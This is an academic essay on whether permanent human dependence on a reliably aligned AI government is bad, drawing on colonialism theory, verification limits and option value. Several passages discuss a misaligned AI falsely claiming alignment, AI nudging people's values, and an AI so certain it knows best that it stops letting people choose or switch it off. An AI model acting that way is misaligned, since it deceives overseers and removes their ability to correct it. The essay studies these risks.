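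An AI ruler could meet Kolodny's requirements without giving anybody a vote. If it ignores everyone's opinions, no person has more political influence than any other, and if an AI system can't hold a rank, nobody ranks below it. This would change if people came to treat the AI as a superior, or if a few people had special influence over it. Otherwise Kolodny's argument gives people no reason to object, and Christiano's gives them one only while they can't verify that the AI is fair. Anyone who still thinks something is missing has to defend the idea, which Kolodny rejects, that it is good for a people to govern itself.

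### Just government by foreigners

The political philosopher David Miller describes collective self-determination as a people's ability to decide on its own laws and policies, free from outside domination. Mill, who worked for the East India Company for over thirty years, did not think every people had a claim to it. He accepted despotism over peoples he considered barbarous if it aimed at their improvement. Few philosophers now agree with him, and several have tried to explain why colonial rule would be wrong even without the massacres and forced labour. They don't doubt that it was brutal, but they set the brutality aside to see if any objection remains, just as one leaves breakdowns out of the tended society.

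In *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), Ypi argues that colonialism is wrong because it creates a political association that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms. She compares it to forced marriage. A woman's parents marry her to a tyrannical drunk, come to regret it, end the marriage, and force her to marry a richer and kinder man. Her life may be better, but she had no say in either marriage. In the same way, a colonial power that replaces a cruel local ruler may improve people's lives and still wrong them by deciding the terms of their political association without them.

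Stilz argues that if we judge a government only by how well it treats people, we treat citizens as "takers" of their institutions, when they also want to be "makers". She doesn't think equal votes are always enough to make them "makers". Suppose France had overthrown Gaddafi in 2011, annexed Libya, governed it justly and given every Libyan the same vote as a Parisian. Stilz thinks Libyans could still object that they wanted a country of their own. They would be unable to see the state as a shared project that they willingly keep going by voting, paying taxes and obeying its laws.

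Stilz says this cooperation has intrinsic value. Dawn Chan (2024), in *Critical Inquiry of Anna Stilz's Account of Decolonization*, objects that Stilz may be confusing intrinsic with extrinsic value. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, since even if the value is extrinsic, citizens can value a state for its own sake because they made it, as the woman values her grandmother's ring.

Renzo (2019), in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, argues that a self-determining group must be able to deliberate and act, and must also be the author of what it does. A hypnotised man acts when he walks and talks on purpose, but he is carrying out the hypnotist's decisions. Even if the hypnotist controls only part of his thinking, he isn't the sole author of his actions. Renzo uses this to explain what is wrong with indirect rule, where a colonial power leaves local rulers in place. In 1926 the British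 governor of Tanganyika set up local authorities under traditional leaders, saying that he wanted the inhabitants to take part in government. Renzo argues that the scheme would have wronged the inhabitants even if it had worked as the governor hoped, because Britain's will would still have partly determined their laws.

In all three accounts one people rules another, and Renzo's definition of the colonial wrong requires it. An AI system has no settlers or homeland. Suppose that the last colonial officials leave behind a machine that carries out their government's policies. The inhabitants are not yet independent. Now suppose that the machine gradually replaces those policies with better ones it has worked out for itself. The inhabitants no longer obey a foreign people, which removes the insult of serving somebody else's empire, but they have no more say over their laws than they had under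 colonial rule.

Ypi's objection loses more force than Renzo's when the ruler is an AI. Equal and reciprocal terms require at least two parties, each with claims that the other ought to hear. If the AI can't have claims of its own, people can hardly be on unequal terms with it. If it can, a standing arrangement in which it always decides and people always comply is what Ypi condemns. Renzo's point about authorship applies either way, because a man hypnotised by a machine is no more the author of his actions than a man hypnotised by a person.

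None of this makes dependence itself the problem. Ypi notes that some former French colonies in Africa are legally independent but still rely on France in almost all economic and political matters, and she doesn't think justice has been restored there. But France can use their dependence to pursue its own purposes. People who depend on AI systems for every meal can still make their own laws if the systems carry out what they decide. But if the systems did so much of people's thinking that they only voted as the systems advised, elections would start to look like Tanganyika's local authorities. Taking advice differs from hypnosis only as long as people can assess the advice and sometimes reject it.

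### When people choose their ruler

Colonial powers usually arrived uninvited, but people might install an AI government by a free vote. This would answer much of the objection that such rule is like a forced marriage, because the people would have chosen it.

But some choices are less free than they look. Ypi notes that colonised peoples often signed treaties when they already depended on goods Europeans had introduced, such as alcohol, or guns that had set off arms races between neighbouring tribes. Countries might hand their armies to AI because their neighbours had done so, and then vote on AI government when only AI could run their hospitals. People can also misunderstand what they are giving up. In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi (1840), Māori chiefs ceded sovereignty over New Zealand to Queen Victoria. In the Māori text, they gave up only the government of the land and kept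 the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship. The founders of the tended society might likewise have meant to delegate only the work of government, and later found that they had handed over the decisions too.

Mill accepts that free nations have sometimes chosen a temporary dictator to end an evil they couldn't end otherwise. He excuses this only if the dictator uses all his power to remove whatever is keeping the nation from freedom, as he believes Solon did in Athens. An AI government that ended a civil war and then handed power back might qualify, but a permanent one would not, even if everybody had voted for it.

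A well-informed vote to set up a permanent AI government would be an act of self-government, but it would also give up self-government for everyone born later, who had no say in it. Nobody consents to the state they are born in either. Ypi answers that citizens are more like children in a family than like a bride in a forced marriage, because children eventually look after the older generation and take over running the household. Under a permanent AI government that took no instructions, later generations would never take over.

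The descendants might nevertheless approve of the arrangement. Americans took Hawaii by force in the 1890s, but the islanders later voted 93 per cent in favour of statehood, and Stilz thinks this removed any case for undoing the annexation. She doesn't insist on full democracy, as long as people's basic rights are secure, they are free to dissent, and a wide majority willingly supports the state. The tended society could easily meet those conditions, unless the AI had shaped its members' opinions so thoroughly that it had produced their approval itself.

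But Stilz values approval because it comes from people whose cooperation keeps the state in existence. The tended society's courts and clinics would run just as well if nobody cooperated beyond staying out of the way. People there could like their government without helping to sustain it. They would be like Stilz's tourist in Brazil, who is glad the country has laws but would be served equally well if Argentina annexed it and applied its own. So if Stilz is right about why self-government matters, popular approval makes AI rule legitimate without restoring what people have lost.

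### The weight of a single vote

Most people have almost no influence on government now, so a sceptic will ask what they would lose under an AI ruler. Suppose six million people vote on a yes-or-no question, each equally likely to vote either way. One person's vote has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of deciding the result. If each voter has a 50.1 per cent chance of voting yes, that chance falls to about 1 in 500 million. Citizens don't decide most questions even as a group, because elected officials have wide discretion between elections, as *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* (2018) points out.

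The usual reply is that a people can govern itself even though no single member's vote decides anything. The six million voters decide the question together, because the result would have been different if enough of them had voted differently. Under an AI that took no account of their opinions, they could all change their minds and the law would stay the same. Stilz similarly argues that the contributions of many citizens together can sustain a state, even though no one citizen's contribution is enough.

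People seem to care about deciding jointly, apart from whether they get their own way. Stilz says she would feel disrespected if the dean of her university overruled her department's choice of a new colleague, even if he then appointed the candidate she had voted for. Renzo describes a couple who disagree about how to bring up their children. If an outsider forces them to do what the husband wanted, the outsider wrongs him as well as his wife, because he also wanted the two of them to decide. In both cases, though, the group is small enough for each person's voice to matter a lot. Someone who would be furious with the dean might care much less about having one voice among several billion.

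The discretion of officials is harder to dismiss, but it also shows how little self-government might require. Mill thought that everyone should have a share in sovereign power, but he favoured representatives because nearly everyone in a large community can take part personally in only very minor portions of public business (end of the chapter *That the Ideally Best Form of Government is Representative Government*). Suppose an AI government had wide discretion for four years at a time, and people could then revise its instructions by majority vote. They would have roughly as much control as voters have over a parliament today, provided they could judge how the four years had gone. They couldn't vote to do without AI, but voters today are in a similar position with electricity, which they can't realistically give up.

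A loss of self-government is also easier to describe as a loss to particular people than the loss of humanity's collective achievements was. Laura Valentini, a critic of Ypi, asked whether colonialism wrongs individuals or the group they form. Renzo answers that it wrongs both, because the group's claim to decide rests on each member's interest in deciding with the others. Han van Wietmarschen also refuses to choose between the two, for different reasons, in *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (2018). If Renzo is right, an AI that ended self-government would make life worse in one respect for each person who wanted to take part in it, even if humanity has no interests of its own.

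Not everyone wants a part in self-government. Einstein reportedly said that he regarded allegiance to a government as a business matter, like dealing with a life insurance company. Renzo accepts that citizens without any commitment to deciding together would not suffer the distinctive wrong of colonialism. Stilz concedes that if most people felt as Einstein did, the objections to a reformed empire would be much weaker, though she expects that most would protest at being annexed. After three centuries of good AI government, most members of the tended society might well feel as Einstein did. They would then have little to complain of by Stilz's or Renzo's standards, because the arrangement would have lasted long enough for them to stop wanting anything else. Someone who finds this unsatisfactory can say that the loss fell on the last generation that still cared, or can return to Mill and argue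 that not caring is part of the harm.

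## What remains bad if the AI stays reliably aligned

People who no longer care about governing themselves may not be making a mistake if the AI will go on governing them well. But "reliably aligned" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the AI does in fact keep governing well, that it would do so even under more difficult conditions, or that people checked its reliability before they came to depend on it.

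An AI system is unfailing if it never in fact stops serving people well. It is robust if it could not easily have failed, even with slightly different training or a run of bad luck. It is verified if people have good grounds to believe that it is robust. An AI system can have one of these properties without the others. One that could easily have failed might never do so, and one that is robust might not be verified. Even a verified AI might fail, because people can have good grounds for a false belief.

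### What each kind of reliability removes

In this table, each column also assumes everything in the columns to its left.

| Concern | The AI is unfailing | It is also robust | It is also verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragility | Weakens: no loss comes, but people are in danger of one | Disappears | Disappears, and people can stop preparing for failure |
| Harmful drift in the AI's values | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
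| Drift in people's values | Stays if the AI serves whatever people now want | Stays on the same condition | Weakens if people can see how the AI influences them |
| Lost agency | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Domination | Stays | Weakens, and disappears if the AI cannot want to interfere | Weakens further, because people have no reason for fear |
| Lost self-government | Stays | Stays | Weakens, because people can see that the AI is fair |

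Fragility is still partly a problem even if the AI never fails. A man who drives home drunk and hits nobody has still endangered his passengers, and they were right to object. If the tended society's AI systems could easily have failed, its members have been endangered in the same way for three centuries.

Permanent dependence may itself make AI's alignment less robust. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes how human choices could keep AI aligned. If AI systems sometimes break down and people prefer to restore the ones that treat them well, treating people well helps a line of AI systems survive. The Victorian writer Samuel Butler similarly suggested that machines might be kind to humans because their existence would depend on ours. Human choices have this influence only while AI systems need people to restore them. In the tended society, people have lost it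 because only AI systems can repair AI systems. Alignment could be robust for another reason, such as aligned systems taking care to build aligned successors, but that would need separate evidence.

Better AI doesn't restore lost agency and could make people feel the loss more. A lifeguard at a pool where nobody can drown can take her job seriously as long as she doesn't know she will never be needed. Once the AI is verified, every amateur surgeon in the tended society would know that nobody will ever need her to operate. She could still write operas or bring up children, as people in the active society do.

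For Pettit, the AI would stop dominating people only if it were unable to want to interfere with them, so whether domination remains depends on why the AI is reliably aligned. Verifying that alignment would meet Christiano's demand that people be able to see that their rulers are just, but it wouldn't give anyone a say in how they are governed. If people already tell the AI what to aim at, they haven't lost self-government.

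### Why people might never be able to verify it

The AI has served the tended society well for three centuries, but by the usual statistical standard this shows only that the risk of serious failure is below about 1 per cent a year.

That is far from what Russell thinks people should demand. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, reports his argument that if one in ten million a year is an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, an acceptable chance of extinction must lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. If that is a yearly figure, people would need about 300 million years without a failure to show from experience alone that the risk is below even one in 100 million. Counting each hospital separately would help only if hospitals failed independently, and the worst failures would affect all of them at once. Russell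 compares advanced AI to an untested aeroplane that carries the whole world, never lands and has to work perfectly for ever.

To do better, people would have to understand how the AI works, and in the tended society they would have to learn this from the AI. Both an aligned system and a misaligned one that wanted people to leave it alone would tell them it was aligned, so the answer is hardly evidence. Asking the same system again would be like Wittgenstein's example of someone buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports were true. Asking a second AI system would be a better check, but people would have to trust its answer too.

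Human experts are sometimes easier to trust than the AI. A patient who can't follow her cardiologist's reasoning can rely on other cardiologists, who studied under different teachers and might gain from exposing a fraud. She can also see whether she gets better. Members of the tended society can also see that their children are healthy and their bread is good, but they can't see whether the AI would behave differently in situations that haven't come up yet.

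The founders could have examined the AI while they still had the skills, but they could vouch only for that version. If the AI systems replace themselves every five years, there have been sixty replacements since. Even if each replacement had a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving alignment, which someone would also have to establish, the chance that all sixty did so is about 94 per cent.

If an AI system could prove that its successor would act well, people who had kept up their mathematics might be able to check the proof without trusting the system. Even if the proof were a million pages long and nobody could read it, they could check it with a short program that they understood. But they would first need a precise statement of what acting well means, and nobody has one.

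People also can't rely on asking themselves whether they are satisfied, since the AI may have shaped their standards. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes giving AI systems and institutions richer models of what people value. It lists as an unsolved problem how to tell whether an AI that helps someone think about her values is really helping or subtly manipulating her.

People deciding whether to close their last medical school can't simply stipulate that the AI is robust, as a philosopher can. If they close the school, they may give up the best means of finding out whether the AI is robust.

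### What the AI is aligned with

Suppose the founders' children vote to close the last hospital where human surgeons train, because patients do better under AI. An AI aligned with their instructions closes the hospital. An AI aligned with their preferences on reflection first works out whether they would still want this after thinking it through with full information. An AI aligned with what is good for them may keep the hospital open even if no amount of reflection would persuade them.

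*Full-Stack Alignment* argues that an assistant built to satisfy people's stated wishes will reinforce passing impulses they would later reject. An AI that followed what people would want on reflection would do better, although it might have less and less to go on if Rousse is right that values come from practising care. An AI that pursued what is good for people would protect them from harmful changes in their values, but it would sometimes have to rule as Mill's good despot would. An obedient AI would leave people in charge but let their values drift.

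### Would an aligned AI prevent the dependence?

If dependence is bad in itself, a good enough AI ought to take that into account. One can turn this thought into an argument that there is nothing left to worry about:

1. A fully aligned AI does what is best for people, all things considered.
2. If permanent dependence is bad in itself, what is best for people takes account of that.
3. So a fully aligned AI will allow permanent dependence only if preventing it would be worse.
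4. So people have no reason to regret permanent dependence under a fully aligned AI.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth doesn't follow from the third. An oncologist who prescribes chemotherapy is doing the best she can for her patient, but the patient still has reason to regret the nausea. Similarly, an aligned AI's decision to allow dependence would be good evidence that the loss was worth accepting, but not that there was no loss.

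The aligned AI might also arrive too late to prevent the dependence. Suppose earlier, less careful systems had already replaced the farmers, and the population had doubled since. A fully aligned AI would then let the dependence continue because ending it would cause a famine, even if it would never have allowed the farmers to be replaced.

Even an AI that served each person perfectly might produce dependence that nobody wanted. Suppose one patient in 1,000 dies when the AI operates and two in 1,000 die when a trainee does. Each patient will ask for the AI. Yet all of them might prefer a society in which trainees did one operation in ten, which would preserve surgery as a human skill and raise the average risk only from 1 to 1.1 in 1,000. If the AI does what each patient asks, no trainee operates. To avoid this, the AI would have to consider what the patients want as a group, perhaps by proposing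 that they vote on a lottery to assign some of them to trainees.

Russell's version of the argument relies on people's wish to keep their abilities. He expects a well-designed machine to respect that wish by leaving some tasks to them, as parents eventually let a child tie her own shoelaces. But parents do this largely because the child will have to manage without them one day. If the AI will always be there, the remaining reason to leave people some tasks is that being able to do them is worthwhile in itself, and people who see nothing wrong with dependence deny that.

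Refusing help also does more harm as the stakes rise. A child left to tie her own laces may be late for school, but a patient may die if an AI surgeon stands aside so that a human can practise. The AI could reasonably decline to cook dinner or solve a crossword, but seldom to do work that keeps people alive. It could make people train on simulators, which would preserve their skills but leave them dependent. It would also be somewhat overbearing for a machine to decide which abilities adults ought to keep, though less so if they had asked it to beforehand, as someone giving up smoking might ask a friend to hide her cigarettes.

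Russell himself gives a reason to doubt that the wish would last. He told 80,000 Hours that scientific curiosity isn't natural, since children who survive alone in the wild don't try to learn physics. He thinks it developed over thousands of years in cultures that rewarded learning because they needed competent people. If curiosity faded once the need had gone, a machine that served only people's current preferences would no longer have a reason to refuse. Designers would have to make it respect what people used to want, or would want on reflection. Russell does not treat contentment as enough. When the interviewer suggested making conscious AI systems happy to serve, he answered that we wouldn't accept giving a person "happy drugs" for the same purpose.

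Existing AI assistants don't consistently act like Russell's parents. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) used 3,000 simulated requests to test 25 assistants for six behaviours, such as encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. It found low to moderate support for human agency, with large differences between developers. In one test, a statistics student asks for help working out why a number keeps falling, but doesn't want to be told the answer. An assistant that asked her guiding questions scored ten out of ten, while one that explained the answer scored zero.

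That student had asked not to be told, so an obedient assistant would have done well. Other tests are closer to the shoelaces example. In one, a user asks the assistant to make a major decision for her, such as whether to quit her job, and gives reasons why it should. The assistant scores well if it hands the decision back. Sturgeon and colleagues suspect that training assistants to follow instructions makes them less likely to do this. They acknowledge that their scores depend on contestable judgements about what supports agency. Newer assistants may also behave differently. Still, the study gives no reason to expect an assistant to protect people's agency merely because it follows instructions well.

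### Whether serving people's intentions uses up their agency

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that AI aligned with people's intentions will tend to reduce their agency, meaning the options for living well that will be open to them in future. This can happen even if the AI is truthful and knows exactly what people value. An AI that needs people's approval can earn it by solving their problems, but making them want simpler things may be easier. People might not notice, because they can feel in control when they aren't.

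Mitelut and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated person who chooses 10,000 times among four options that are equally good on average. Random influences change how much she values each option, and she keeps choosing all four. They then add an AI that recommends whichever option it thinks she values most and makes her value that option slightly more. This nudge is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but she ends up choosing a single option.

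Small nudges can do this because random influences partly cancel out. In a simple random walk, 10,000 steps of length one typically leave a walker about 100 units from where she started. A nudge of 0.005 per step, always in the same direction, moves her 50 units over the same period. An AI that remembered only her original values slowed the loss of options but didn't prevent it.

The simulation shows how a slight but constant influence can add up, but not that an aligned AI would exert one, because the modellers built the influence in. An AI that knew she wanted to keep her options could correct for its own influence. When Mitelut and colleagues limited how far the AI could change an option's value, her choices stayed more varied.

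They concede much of Russell's point in a footnote, saying that ordinary alignment would be acceptable if the AI's task included preserving people's long-term agency. They want designers to make this a separate goal rather than hope the AI infers it. This is sensible for AI that seeks instructions or approval, since people can approve of losing their agency. But an AI aligned with what is good for people would already count lost agency against a plan, to the extent that agency is good, even if no one complained.

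Their proposed formula would not do much to prevent permanent dependence, however. It scores an action by the goals it leaves open:

score = Σ *U*ᵢ × *f*(*g*ᵢ)

Here *f*(*g*ᵢ) is how much goal *i* is worth to a person after the action, given her chance of achieving it. The factor *U*ᵢ is 1 if the goal has kept its value, and a penalty figure if it has lost some. Suppose living without AI is worth 3 and good health is worth 5, and dependence raises health to 12 and reduces living without AI to 0. The goals are worth 8 in total before the action, and the action scores 12. The penalty makes no difference because it multiplies a value of 0. The formula can therefore penalise an action that reduces an option's value, but it adds no penalty if the action destroys the option. Subtracting an amount based on how much value the goal lost would fix this.

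### The case for handing over decisions

Some critics of Kulveit and colleagues think people should want to hand decisions to AI once it is well aligned, because human beings are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI could be better in all these respects. On this view, giving it control could be very good, and refusing could be a grave mistake. Handing over decisions might even give people more control over what happens to them, much as a passenger is more likely to reach Lisbon with a good pilot than by flying the plane herself.

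This is a strong argument for delegation. A society that insisted on human judges and surgeons while thousands of people were wrongly imprisoned or died in surgery would be putting its pride ahead of their freedom and lives. But the passenger's dependence ends in Lisbon, while permanent dependence on AI would not end. The argument supports permanent dependence only if keeping an alternative would require great sacrifices, or if people would use it to overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

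The two sides also mean different things by alignment, so both could be right. Mitelut and colleagues worry about AI that serves people's intentions, while the critics imagine AI with better motives and judgement than people have. Mitelut and colleagues also ask whether it could ever be completely safe to hand over nearly all human agency, and who would have the right to decide. If the AI were robust, that would answer the question about safety, at least for anyone able to verify it, but not the question of who has the right to decide.

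### Keeping the choice open

People who knew that their AI would never fail might still be unsure whether they ought to depend on it. Suppose they think it 80 per cent likely that dependence makes life better by 5 units on some scale. They think it 20 per cent likely that independence matters so much that dependence makes life worse by 10. Staying independent counts as 0. The expected value of permanent dependence is

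0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2

which is better than staying independent. But suppose they could depend on AI for a while, discover which view was right, and go back if they had been wrong. Leaving aside anything they lost in the meantime, they could then expect

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4

The extra 2 units are the option value of being able to go back. If there is only a probability *q* that they will ever find out which view is right, the option is worth 2*q*, so it is worth keeping as long as the spare farmland and training cost less than that.

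Permanence is therefore instrumentally bad even with a perfect AI, because people can still be wrong about how to live. This reason also differs from Mitelut and colleagues' concern with agency. They count any option that could lead to a good life, whereas an option has option value only if someone might at some point have reason to take it.

If people stopped asking how they ought to live, *q* would be close to zero and there would be little point in keeping the option. People would also find it hard to learn much about independence if nobody practised it. A few thousand volunteers could live without AI in one valley, with little disruption to everyone else. They couldn't feed billions of people, but they could show others what life without AI was like.

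The AI might also let people choose again whether to depend on it. If the tended society asked to become independent, the AI could design simpler farms and teach people to run them. The population would have to fall before those farms could feed everyone, so the change might take several generations of small families. If the AI would reliably do this on request, the dependence was never strictly permanent.

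Whether an AI would agree depends partly on how sure it is that it knows best. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) discusses assistance games, which are models of a machine helping a person whose goals it doesn't fully know. If the machine treats her decision to switch it off as evidence about her goals, it can have reason to keep the switch working. With the figures above, an AI that is 80 per cent sure that people are better off dependent expects a value of 2 if it carries on regardless, and 4 if it lets them choose, assuming they choose correctly.

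That advantage shrinks as the AI becomes more certain. If it is 99 per cent sure that people are better off dependent, carrying on is worth 4.85 and letting them choose is worth at most 4.95. It should let them choose only if people who are better off dependent would leave by mistake less than about 2 per cent of the time. After three centuries of studying people, an AI that pursued their good might therefore have very little reason to offer them the choice, whereas an obedient AI would reopen the choice however sure it was.

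It is debatable whether people still have an option that only the AI can exercise. A prisoner whose kindly guard would unlock the door if asked can't get out alone, and neither can a woman who needs her paid assistant's help to leave her flat. But the woman can dismiss an assistant who refuses and hire another, whereas the prisoner can only hope that the guard stays kind. People would be more like the woman than the prisoner if they could replace one AI system with another.

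The prisoner's option to leave keeps its value if the door will open when he asks and he knows that he can ask. Republican political theorists will say that he still isn't free. People who depend on an AI would likewise need to know that it would help them stop. Otherwise they might never ask, and eventually they might not want to stop.

### How much is lost

Even if the AI is robust and verified, cares about people's agency, and would help them end their dependence if they asked, they still don't do the work that keeps them alive. Republican philosophers may add that people live by the AI's permission, and defenders of self-government may also object if the AI makes the laws. But the benefits of AI could outweigh these losses. Suppose that dependence lowers the value of every life by 1 per cent, and that AI medicine lengthens an 80-year life by ten equally good years. A 90-year life at 99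 per cent of its value is worth about 89 ordinary years, so everyone gains. People would be better off without the AI only if the loss exceeded about 11 per cent.

Among five billion people, however, a loss of 1 per cent adds up to the worth of 50 million lives in every generation. The longer lives don't make up for this if people could have had the same medicine and kept the ability to do without AI, as they do in the capable society. In that case, we should weigh the loss only against the cost of maintaining the spare hospitals and land.

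The figure of 1 per cent is invented. None of the experience machine studies measured how many years of life people would give up to be independent of an AI they knew to be reliable. Russell seems to fear a much larger loss. Whitworth reports him asking whether people could live with a safe superintelligence in "a healthy, vigorous way" or whether it would leave everyone without a purpose. Russell keeps asking people to describe how such a life might work, and says nobody can. Their failure is weak evidence against such a life, since a medieval ploughman couldn't have described what people now do in retirement. His question about why children would go to school is harder to dismiss. People in the active society need to learn a great deal that nobody requires them to know, and a society that failed to teach it could turn into the passive one.

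Mitelut and colleagues describe an extreme case, the "domestication" of humans, in which people have their basic needs met and feel in control but have little else, and AI closes off the prospect of anything better. They regard this as an existential risk, which seems fair if people could never develop further. But "existential risk" doesn't fit a society that keeps 99 per cent of what makes life worth living, because an existential catastrophe has to destroy humanity's potential or drastically reduce it. A permanent loss can be much smaller than that. When the last speaker of a language dies, for example, something valuable is lost forever, but humanity's prospects are much the same.

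A loss can be enormous even if it falls well short of an existential catastrophe. Losing 1 per cent of the value of every life over a thousand generations adds up to the whole value of ten generations. If people weigh risks by their expected loss, that is about as bad as a 1 per cent chance of losing the entire future. They should accept the loss if the only way to avoid it would raise the chance of extinction by two percentage points, but choose independence if that would raise the chance by only half a point.
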